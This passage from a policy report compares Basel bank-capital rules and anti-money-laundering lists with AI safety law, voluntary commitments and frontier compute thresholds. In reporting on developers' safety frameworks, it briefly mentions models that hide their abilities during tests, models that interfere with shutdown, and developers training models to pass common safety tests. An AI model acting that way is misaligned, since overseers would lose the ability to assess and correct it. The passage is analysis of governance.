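The voluntary-first view best fits events inside the United States. Anthropic opened itself to embedded evaluators, the White House accord adopted similar ideas for six companies, and Amodei then asked Congress to require them. These events followed the predicted order within about three months, though Congress has not acted. The United States and China have taken only the first, voluntary step with each other. An agreed definition of an incident, or the names of the officials who must answer a call, would be better evidence of progress than another summit statement.

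The view that voluntary norms substitute for law accurately describes federal policy, since the president praised the companies' promises and rejected strong regulation within two months. Critics of Anthropic's draft add that a weak statute can also displace a strong one, a possibility this view tends to overlook. A weak statute does so more firmly than a voluntary pact because it can override state law and only Congress can then strengthen it.

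Networks of regulators have had the least visible influence on the steps described here. None of those steps began with the AI safety institutes, although any law that requires testing would need their methods. Verdier's prediction that networks struggle when members' interests differ looks right, and secret American rules on access could make the networks' work even harder.

The evidence that market power drives convergence is mixed. Bradford's account explains why most leading American developers signed the European Code, and perhaps why companies with less to lose in Europe did not. Drezner's account explains why the undefined guardrails of Shenzhen, which are close to what he calls sham standards, have changed nothing yet. Neither Bradford nor Drezner anticipated that a great power would use its strongest tool to keep its own company's product away from foreigners.

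California has driven the clearest convergence in the wording of AI safety rules. New York copied much of California's law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state that has legislated on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft federal bill used California's thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. Like the exporters in Vogel's account, Anthropic wanted a Californian standard to apply more widely, but its draft would have stopped California and the other states from tightening their own rules on frontier AI.

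## Did convergence make financial rules stricter or weaker

Bank regulators have coordinated across borders for half a century, and their common standard has become stricter at some times and weaker at others. The international rules on bank capital tightened in 1988, loosened for many large banks in the 2000s and tightened sharply after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2026 the United States set out to loosen its version, and the European Union began adjusting its own to match.

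### A committee with no legal power

The German bank Herstatt failed in 1974 and left foreign banks unpaid. At the end of that year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. By its own account, the committee has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force, and it relies on its members' commitments.

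The Basel Committee's members are central banks and bank supervisors, which have plenty of power at home. They negotiate a standard in Basel, their governors endorse it, and each agency then writes it into national rules. The Committee's July 1988 agreement, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, left each country to decide how to do this. Four American agencies finalised binding rules in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*. The European Community put a similar capital ratio into a directive the same year and applied it to all its banks, although the Committee had written the standard for banks with international business. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999) reports that about 100 countries had adopted the Basel standard within a decade.

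On Abbott and Snidal's scales, the agreement rates about [–,P,–] because it was precise but not binding. The national rules that copied it were close to [O,P,D]. Countries outside the Committee took no part in the negotiations, but they had a reason to follow the agreement, because standards the Committee issued in 1992 let a host country restrict or turn away a foreign bank whose home supervisor was inadequate.

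### What the 1988 rule required

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 rule required capital of at least 8 percent of a bank's assets, after weighting each asset by its supposed risk. The table applies the rule to an imaginary bank with 100 in each of four kinds of asset.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount | Capital needed (8%) |
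|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Loans to banks in OECD countries | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Bonds of OECD governments | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | | 170 | 13.6 |

At least half of the 13.6 had to be core capital, meaning shares and published reserves. The bank could lose 3.4 percent of its total assets before its capital was gone.

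The weights were deliberately simple, and some were odd. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to the safest multinational as for one to a struggling restaurant. The rules used OECD membership as a proxy for creditworthiness, so a bank needed no capital to lend dollars to the government of Turkey but $8 for every $100 it lent to Singapore.

The definition of capital was a compromise too. Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares bought cheaply decades earlier. The rule let banks count 45 percent of the unrecorded gain on such shares as supplementary capital, so a bank that had paid 20 for shares now worth 120 could add 45. When the Tokyo stock market collapsed after 1989, much of this capital disappeared just as the banks' loans went bad. In its July 1988 reply to comments, though, the Basel Committee rejected some other changes to the definition because they would have weakened the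 emphasis on high-quality capital.

It was not obvious beforehand that the common rule would be stricter than the national rules it replaced. Germany's supervisors could not tell whether it would make their own rules stricter, because it raised the required ratio but also let more kinds of capital count toward it.

### Why regulators wanted an international rule

The political scientist David Andrew Singer explains in *Capital Rules* (2004) when national regulators seek stricter rules abroad. In his account, a legislature leaves its regulator alone as long as banks don't fail in alarming numbers or lose business to foreign competitors. Stricter rules help prevent failures but make it harder for banks to compete. Most of the time, some level of strictness satisfies both demands. A crisis makes legislators want stricter rules, and growing foreign competition makes them want lighter ones. If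 both happen together, no national rule may be acceptable, and the regulator can solve the problem by getting foreign regulators to tighten their rules as well.

American regulators were in this position in the 1980s. The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 exposed how little capital the largest American banks had, and in 1983 Congress told regulators to strengthen the requirements and to press other governments to do the same. Japanese banks, which held less capital relative to their assets, were winning international business. In January 1987 the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced a joint standard that they could apply to foreign banks in New York and London. The rest of the Committee published a common proposal that December. This sequence also fits Simmons's model, in which a dominant financial centre suffers when others do not copy its rules.

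A theory of why regulators seek common rules should also explain why they sometimes don't. Singer compares the bank capital rules with those for securities firms, which IOSCO tried and failed to agree on in the early 1990s. The American securities regulator was less caught between the pressures of crisis and competition than the bank regulators had been, and it had little to gain from an agreement that might have weakened its own strict rule. The comparison covers only a few negotiations, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

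Singer's account implies that regulators who tighten common rules after a crisis are likely to come under pressure to loosen them if nothing goes wrong for long enough. People forget the crisis, while foreign competition continues.

### The level from 1988 to 2017

Jackson and colleagues, a working group of the Committee itself, reviewed over 130 research papers and found that the average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. The ratio rose much more in countries whose banks had started near or below 8 percent, as a minimum standard should cause it to. But investors were also demanding more capital in these years, partly because a common ratio made weak banks easier to spot, and the group could not separate the effect of the standard from that of investor demand. It was more confident that firmly applied standards made weak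 banks rebuild their capital faster.

Banks also learned to work around the rule. Suppose a bank has 100 of loans to strong companies and 100 to weak ones. The rule requires 8 of capital against each group, although investors would accept much less behind the strong loans. The bank can package the strong loans as securities, sell them and keep the weak ones. This raises its capital ratio but leaves it with riskier loans on average. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had about $200 billion of such securities outstanding, not counting mortgages, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Banks had other motives for some of this, but Jackson and colleagues concluded that for some banks the ratio was starting to lose its meaning.

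The Committee responded with Basel II, published in 2004 after almost six years of preparation. It let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, subject to a supervisor's approval. The Committee intended to match capital to risk more closely while leaving the total roughly unchanged. But a 2005 American study of 26 institutions found that their minimum requirements would fall by 15.5 percent in total, and by 26 percent for the median institution. The Committee's own study a year later predicted a fall of 6.8 percent for large banks in the Group of Ten. American regulators slowed adoption and added limits on how far requirements could drop, while Europe went ahead.

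In June 2007, the British mortgage lender Northern Rock won approval to use its own models to calculate its capital requirements. The risk weight on its home mortgages would fall from 50 percent to 15 percent, reducing the capital required for every £100 of mortgages from £4 to £1.20. The bank announced a higher dividend in July, and in September its customers queued to withdraw their money. A parliamentary inquiry later criticised the supervisor for letting the bank's capital weaken at that time. The immediate cause of the run was that the bank could no longer borrow in the markets, which more capital might not have prevented.

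Basel III, agreed in 2010, reversed the direction by making the rules stricter. Banks had needed common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, of only about 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. The new minimum was 4.5 percent plus a buffer of 2.5, with more for the largest banks. The Committee also added a cap on total borrowing that ignores risk weights, and requirements to hold cash-like assets. When the Committee applied the new definition of common equity to large banks' accounts for the end of 2009, their average ratio dropped from 11.1 percent to 5.7, and they would have needed another €577 billion to reach 7 percent, the minimum plus the buffer. By the end of 2017 the average was about 13 percent.

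| Period | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Average total capital ratio, major Group of Ten banks | 9.3% |
| 1996 | The same | 11.2% |
| 2005 and 2006 | Predicted change in minimum requirements under Basel II | –15.5% in the US study, –6.8% for large Group of Ten banks |
| End of 2009 | Average common equity ratio of large banks, Basel III definition | 5.7% |
| End of 2017 | The same | About 13% |
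| March 2026 | Change in common equity requirements for the largest US banks, as proposed | –2.4%, or –4.8% with stress-test changes |

The 1996 and 2017 ratios are not comparable because they measure different things. Mortgages show why comparison is difficult. Under the 1988 rules, a bank that lent $100 against homes, at three-quarters of their value, needed $4 of capital, of which as little as $1 could be common equity. The standard method in the final version of Basel III gives these mortgages a risk weight of 30 percent, so the bank needs $3.15 of capital including the buffer, with at least $2.10 in common equity. The total requirement has fallen by about a fifth, but the minimum common equity, which absorbs losses most reliably, has roughly doubled.

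### How members check one another

By 2012 the Committee had decided that trusting its members was not enough, and began to review how each one carried out Basel III. A team of experts from other member countries compares the national rules with the Basel text, clause by clause, then visits the regulators and some of the banks. It estimates how much each deviation changes banks' capital, so that a harmless difference in wording doesn't count against a country. The Committee publishes the report with one of four grades, from "compliant" to "non-compliant".

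By 2016 the Basel Committee had reviewed every member's main capital rules, and many members had changed their rules during their reviews. Fixing a problem before the review was published could improve a member's grade. In December 2014, however, the Committee rated the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, partly because the EU exempted banks from holding capital against a certain risk on derivatives with ordinary companies. The EU kept the exemption and was not penalized. The United States received the second-highest grade that same month.

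In 2013 the Committee also published the results of a test in which 32 banks used their own models to assess the same hypothetical loans. For most banks, the differences between models would have moved a 10 percent capital ratio by less than one percentage point, but at the extremes the ratio could have been 8 or 12 percent. An investor comparing two banks' ratios could not tell whether the one that looked safer had safer loans or a more generous model.

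That study helped to produce the last part of Basel III, which the Committee agreed in 2017. That part includes an "output floor", which stops a bank's models from reducing its total weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard method gives. If the models give 50 and the standard method gives 100, the bank must use 72.5. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, it then needs 5.8 of capital instead of 4.

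### The last Basel III rules in 2026

Members were supposed to have the 2017 rules in force by January 2022, but the Committee postponed this to 2023 because of the pandemic. American regulators proposed their version in 2023. It went beyond the Basel text and would have raised capital requirements significantly. According to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), it failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it. An earlier version might have raised requirements by 20 percent, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026).

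The agencies started again in March 2026 with three proposals. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) records staff telling the governors that these would lower the largest banks' common equity requirements by 2.4 percent. With changes to the Fed's stress tests, which estimate banks' losses in an imaginary recession, the reduction would be 4.8 percent. Governor Michael Barr asked for the total in dollars, including a borrowing rule that was already final, and was told that required core capital across the banking system would fall by about $117 billion, a little under 6 percent of what banks hold. Staff expected the chance of bank failures to rise by "an immaterial amount".

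Staff told the governors that even after these cuts, American requirements would be higher overall than the Basel standards. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said the biggest departure from Basel was to stop banks using their own models for credit risk, which makes the American rule stricter on that point. Under the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), banks would still use models for trading risks. Bowman also said that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part in it. *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the final vote that month.

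The EU has applied most of the 2017 rules since January 2025 and is phasing in the output floor until 2030, but its banks compete with American ones in trading. In May 2026, *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) described the American rejection of the floor as leaving the EU with difficult decisions. *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would also rewrite its rules on trading risk to keep the playing field level with the United States. In June the Commission announced a three-year delay to those trading rules to see what the United States and Britain would do (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). *Bruxelas suspende temporariamente regras de capital de mercado* (Alves, 2026) describes the delay as a temporary cushion that leaves the framework on the books but keeps European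 banks' requirements from jumping in 2027 while their competitors' stay the same. Britain had already postponed its version of the 2017 rules by a year, to January 2027, to see the American plans first.

This is close to what Singer's argument implies for quiet years, although these were not entirely quiet. Several American banks failed in the spring of 2023, yet the stricter proposal that summer still did not survive. Other regulators are now waiting for the United States, the largest market, to act, so its decision also affects requirements in London and Frankfurt. The common standard has not stopped this, but it has limited how far each regulator can depart from it without having to explain itself, and nobody has proposed returning to the common equity levels of 2007.

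### A common floor or a shared mistake

Supporters of the Basel rules value them because they stop countries from undercutting one another. A country that lets its banks hold little capital helps them lend more cheaply, which puts pressure on other countries to do the same. With a shared minimum, a regulator can refuse its banks' demands for lower requirements by pointing out that their competitors face the same rule. The rise in capital ratios after 1988 supports this view, as does the decision by American and British supervisors to set many banks' requirements above the 8 percent minimum.

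The evidence that the 1988 Basel Accord made competition fairer is weaker. Jackson and colleagues found no persuasive evidence either way. In *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), John Wagster studied how news about the agreement affected the share prices of 57 banks in seven countries. If the agreement had removed an unfair Japanese advantage, Japanese banks' shares should have fallen, but they were the only group that gained, by about 32 percent in total. Japanese shares were booming at the time, which makes the size of the gain doubtful, but there is no sign that investors expected the rule to hurt these banks.

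By contrast, Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) that a common rule spreads its own errors. Regulators know too little to set risk weights correctly, she writes, and financial markets change too fast for any setting to stay correct. If every country uses the same weights, banks everywhere have a reason to buy the assets whose weights are too low, and they all lose money when those assets fail. If national rules differed, fewer banks would make the same mistake, and regulators could compare the results.

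Mortgage securities are Romano's best evidence. Under the 1988 weights, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages it held. A 2001 American rule gave top-rated securities backed by the same kind of mortgages a 20 percent weight, which cut the requirement to $1.60. For large banks using Basel II's most advanced method, the weight could be as low as 7 percent, which meant $0.56 of capital. European and American banks bought huge quantities of these securities and lost heavily on them from 2007.

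Government bonds are a second example. Banks in the euro area held Greek government debt with no capital behind it, and in 2012 Greece made private holders accept a cut of more than half the bonds' face value. Banks in Cyprus lost about €4.5 billion, nearly a quarter of the country's annual output, and Cyprus needed an international rescue the next year.

Harmonisation is less clearly to blame for these two examples than it appears. American regulators chose the 20 percent weight three years before Basel II, and Basel II let countries choose whether to keep the zero weight for their own governments' bonds. American banks had not yet switched to Basel II when the crisis began. Countries also had more room to differ within the Basel system than Romano suggests. Canada required more capital than the Basel minimum and limited its banks' total borrowing, and none of its large banks failed. Spain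 made banks hold capital against the off-balance-sheet vehicles that other countries ignored, so Spanish banks hardly used them, though many later collapsed because of ordinary property loans. These cases support Romano's point that differences are useful.

Romano would keep the common rules but let a country depart from them if it first explained the departure to the Committee. The other members could object only if the departure would increase the risk to the financial system as a whole. They would review it again later and could withdraw permission. The American plans of 2026 depart from the rules without that procedure. The Committee will presumably grade them, but only after they are in force.

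A similar problem could arise with AI. The European, Californian and South Korean laws all single out models by the amount of computation used in training, a measure about as crude as OECD membership was for creditworthiness. If governments also agreed on one set of safety tests, a dangerous ability that those tests missed would go unnoticed in every country, and developers would have a reason to train their models to pass those tests. Judging by the bank rules, a partial solution would be to agree on a minimum set of tests and let countries add their own, so that some countries would find what the common tests had missed.

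### Public lists that bind outsiders

The Basel Committee mostly relies on its members to adopt its standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, also pressures countries that never joined. It has about 40 members. Its 40 nonbinding recommendations call on governments to criminalize money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and to require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

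In June 2000 the task force published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories. Under the current system, experts review a country's laws and how well they work. A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve. If it does not, it goes on the "grey list", officially the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, and agrees to a plan with deadlines. The task force puts the worst cases, in recent years North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, on a "black list" and asks its members to take measures against them.

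Banks have to act on the task force's lists only when their own governments' laws require it. EU law, for example, requires extra checks on business involving countries that the European Commission considers high-risk, and the Commission largely copies the task force's lists. A bank in Frankfurt then has to ask a customer in a listed country for more documents and examine each payment more closely. It may charge more or turn the customer away. Banks in the listed country lose foreign partners and complain to their finance minister. This is incorporation by reference, as with the American helmet standards, except that the people who bear the burden live in another country and had no vote on the standard.

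*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It estimated that a country's capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of its annual output when it joined the grey list. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, and the paper could not fully rule out their influence, although it used machine learning to choose which ones to control for. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, used records of payments between banks and found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Robert Kudrle's 2009 study of tax havens on the earlier lists found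 no consistent effect.

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), by the American political scientist Julia Morse, examines whether the lists change laws. After 2010 a country became eligible for listing mainly if it did badly on at least ten of 16 key recommendations. Morse could therefore compare listed countries with others that were also weak but were not listed. Listed countries were quicker to make the financing of terrorism a crime that met the task force's standard. The effect was stronger where a country depended more on international banks, which suggests that the banks, and not just embarrassment, were part of the reason.

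A country may act before it is listed. After a poor review in 2021, South Africa amended five statutes in December 2022 to avoid the grey list. The task force listed it two months later anyway, gave it 22 tasks to complete, and removed it in October 2025.

The lists have strengthened written rules more than enforcement. In a 2022 report, the task force found that 76 percent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent scored low or moderate on how well banks and other businesses prevented money laundering. A government that needs to get off the list can pass a law in a few months, while training investigators takes years and produces little that a reviewer can check.

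They also work far better on weak countries than on strong ones, as one would expect of what Drezner calls club standards. In 2016 the task force gave the United States its lowest rating on one important recommendation, because anyone could set up an American company without revealing who really owned it. But it never put the United States on the grey list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that made companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from it.

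## Do binding AI rules ask for more or less than the voluntary ones

The bank capital rules became stricter and then looser more than once over four decades. AI safety law is much younger, but its demands are already clear enough to compare with what companies had promised. The comparison below gives separate scores, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (demanding), for whom a rule covers, what it requires, who checks compliance, and the penalty for a breach. The scores are rough judgements, and adding them up would make little sense because a huge fine for breaking a trivial duty achieves very little.

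| | Seoul commitments | EU duties with the Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | 1: the 20 companies that signed | 3: providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and of smaller models the EU designates | 2: developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | 2: the same |
| What it requires | 2: a published plan, and a promise to stop if risks exceed the company's thresholds | 3: testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports, and no release if risks are unacceptable | 2: a published plan that the company must follow, incident reports, whistleblower protection | 2: much the same, with faster incident reports but no whistleblower clause |
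| Who checks | 0: nobody with authority | 3: the AI Office, and outside evaluators for most new models | 1: the attorney general can sue, and a state office receives reports | 2: the attorney general, and an office that can write rules |
| What a breach costs | 0: reputation only | 3: up to 3 percent of turnover, or withdrawal of the model | 1: up to $1 million per violation | 1: up to $1 million, then $3 million |

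The laws added most in the last two rows, where the Seoul text had nothing. Their fines differ widely. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe the EU $600 million, while a single Californian penalty would be at most $1 million. A state could seek several penalties at once, but it would need hundreds to match the EU fine.

At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. California's and New York's laws require this only if a company writes the promise into its own framework. The EU Code keeps the commitment but lets each company judge the risks itself.

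The state laws also lost some coverage, because smaller Seoul signatories such as Cohere probably train nothing above the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI to show how much the threshold matters. In May 2026 Epoch listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covered roughly six times as many. The list is surely incomplete, because many developers no longer disclose their training computation. Anthropic, for example, published a compliance framework for SB 53 although none of its models is among the three.

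### What the bills lost before they became law

The final texts ask for less than most of their early drafts did. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and put duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. CSIS reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have thought it too burdensome at the time. The bills that followed left out both requirements and dropped others before reaching their final form.

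| Bill | Early version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yearly audits by independent third parties | Companies say whether they used outside assessors |
| SB 53 | The attorney general could propose covering smaller developers | A state department advises on definitions each year |
| SB 53 | A catastrophe meant at least 100 deaths | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| RAISE | No release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
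| RAISE | Safety plan due before release | Safety plan required, but not before release |
| RAISE | Third-party audits and whistleblower protection | Neither |
| RAISE | Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California legislators added the audit clause to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. The California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. In New York, according to City & State (2025), Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators got some of the omitted provisions restored.

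Lobbying alone did not set the level. SB 53's death threshold became stricter, and the bill added loss of control over a model to the risks that developers must address. The weaker bills also have to be compared with what could have passed, and California's stronger bill was vetoed. CSIS observes that the states enacted the versions that mirrored what leading companies already did. Such a law demands little of careful developers but rather more of careless ones.

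Outside audits were controversial in Europe as well. Some objected that the Code's evaluation rule went beyond the AI Act; this was the companies' position. Yoshua Bengio argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The rule survived with two exceptions. Illinois went further than California and New York by keeping mandatory audits in its law, SB 315.

### How well companies kept their voluntary promises

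A voluntary promise that companies keep may protect people better than a weak law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test so far of whether companies keep such promises. It scores 16 companies on eight commitments negotiated by the Biden administration, which most of the companies accepted in 2023. The commitments cover matters such as outside testing, the security of model weights and public reporting.

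The team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording, and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

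The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had joined a year after most of the others, scored 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the rest.

Some of the details are more useful than the ranking:

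- Companies did worst on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 in another. The scores it describes for individual companies work out at about 17.
- They did best on marking AI-made content, at 92 percent, but half of them made no image or audio models and got full marks for having nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84.
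- Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Except on public reporting, the companies had never promised to disclose what they did. Some of the commitments were also so vague that nearly anything would satisfy them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The study's biggest limit is its lack of a baseline. A company that tested its models before 2023 and continued to do so would score well even if the promise had changed nothing.

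Other checks from the period also found companies falling short of their voluntary commitments. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let the British government test models before release. Six months later, three of them had not provided that access, according to a *Politico* report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Several companies also missed the Seoul deadline of February 2025 for publishing a framework. xAI had only a draft by then and missed its own later deadline for the final version.

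The Midas Project, a watchdog group, grades companies on the Seoul promises. In the grades CSIS cites, Anthropic ranked highest with a B–, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities such as helping with bioterrorism. No company scored above a C+ in the index's December 2025 edition. Both groups want stricter safety rules and chose demanding criteria, so the companies' ranking is more informative than their grades.

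### How developers rewrote their own safety frameworks

Companies can also keep a promise by changing it. The three developers with the longest-standing frameworks all revised them in 2025 or early 2026.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. It also removed persuasion from the severe risks that the framework tracks, and said its rules for users would address it instead. It began studying some new dangers, including models that hide their abilities during tests.

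Google DeepMind mostly widened its framework. In September 2025 it added the risks of harmful manipulation and of a model interfering with attempts to shut it down. But it had said that some of its measures would protect society only if other developers adopted them.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its 2023 policy said it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, separated Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry and dropped the firm promise to pause alone. Anthropic argued that stopping while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that a single company probably could not meet some of the highest security standards. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on its models' risks and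 a published list of safety goals.

Developers loosened their promises to stop but tightened their promises to look for dangers and disclose them, as the argument by Downs and colleagues about depth would predict. Publishing a report costs a company little even if its competitors publish nothing, but a pause is expensive unless they pause too. OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's 14-day speed limit in late 2026 don't fit this pattern neatly, but either company can reverse its decision.

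California's SB 53 does not prevent this kind of loosening, because it lets developers revise their frameworks. It is more useful against a company that ignores its current framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous and required those safeguards only in some circumstances. A court could now have to interpret the framework to settle such a dispute, which before 2026 would have mattered mainly for the company's reputation.

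### How a fixed threshold ages

Training computation is a convenient way to decide which models a rule covers because a developer can measure it before anyone tests the model, but a fixed limit becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three every year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models up to 2023. Suppose also that a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, first appears in a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations.

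| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Above the 10²⁶ limit in California and New York? | Above the EU's 10²⁵ limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes, barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

If efficiency triples each year, a model with the same ability needs a ninth of the original computation after two years, and a developer could build it without the state laws applying at all. About five weeks later, it would also fall below the EU's limit. If efficiency only doubled each year, the model would still need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations after two years and would fall below the EU's limit after about 3.3 years in total.

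The rule would continue to cover the newest and largest models, but it would miss smaller companies' models that can do what older large models could. The harm this causes depends on the ability. Software companies may have used equally capable models to fix the flaws that a two-year-old hacking model can find, but a recipe for a pathogen doesn't become safer with time. California's rule goes out of date a little more slowly because it counts the computation a developer uses for fine-tuning and later modifications as well as for the first training run.

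As developers spend more on training, thresholds also become too broad, because ordinary models eventually pass a limit that lawmakers intended for the frontier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that critics of SB 1047 raised both problems, arguing that a fixed number might catch routine models and miss smaller ones with dangerous abilities. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, regards computation as a workable proxy but wants definitions that lawmakers can update and that depend on what models can do. Such definitions would be better in principle, but a developer cannot know for certain what a model can do until it has trained and tested it, so computation would probably remain the trigger for the first tests.

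### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Where a state law has gaps like this, another state can write a better one, unless federal law pre-empts it. Pre-emption can set a floor, which imposes minimum duties and lets states add to them, or a ceiling, which displaces state laws, including stricter ones. Supporters of a ceiling want one set of rules for the whole country, and their case has some force because developers sell the same model in all fifty states.

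Congress has considered several proposals to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would not have replaced them with federal duties. When Republicans revived the idea that autumn, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, told Tech Brew that this was a push to ban state laws and had nothing to do with a federal standard (*Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, 2025). Bores did not defend a patchwork of laws as a good long-term result, but said state lawmakers had been working together to make their laws similar.

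In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. About a week after the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single federal rulebook (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026), and a week later Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) reported in May that the task force existed but important parts of the December plan had stalled.

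In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the first serious attempt to combine pre-emption with federal safety duties. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft's requirements with those of California, New York and Illinois.

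| | June 2026 federal draft | Compared with the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Only those with revenue above $50 million | Narrower, since the states put some duties on smaller developers too |
| Audits | By a licensed auditor within a year, then every six months | Stricter than California and New York, which require none |
| Incidents | No actual harm needed, but deception of the developer does not count | Broader in one way and narrower in another |
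| Deadline for reports | 15 days | The same as California, slower than New York's 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | Weaker than California, which also requires an anonymous internal channel |
| Penalty | $1 million per violation per day | Lower than New York's maximum for repeat violations |

The draft would have made requirements stricter when it took effect, at least in California and New York, because the audits it required matter more than most of what it dropped. It would then have stopped those states from making requirements any stricter for three years. Over those years, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 27 if training efficiency tripled each year.

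The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but recommended that Congress reject it, because the institute wanted narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers. The sponsors' revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, would still create one national standard for transparency, audits and reports of catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower pre-emption and strong audit clauses in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

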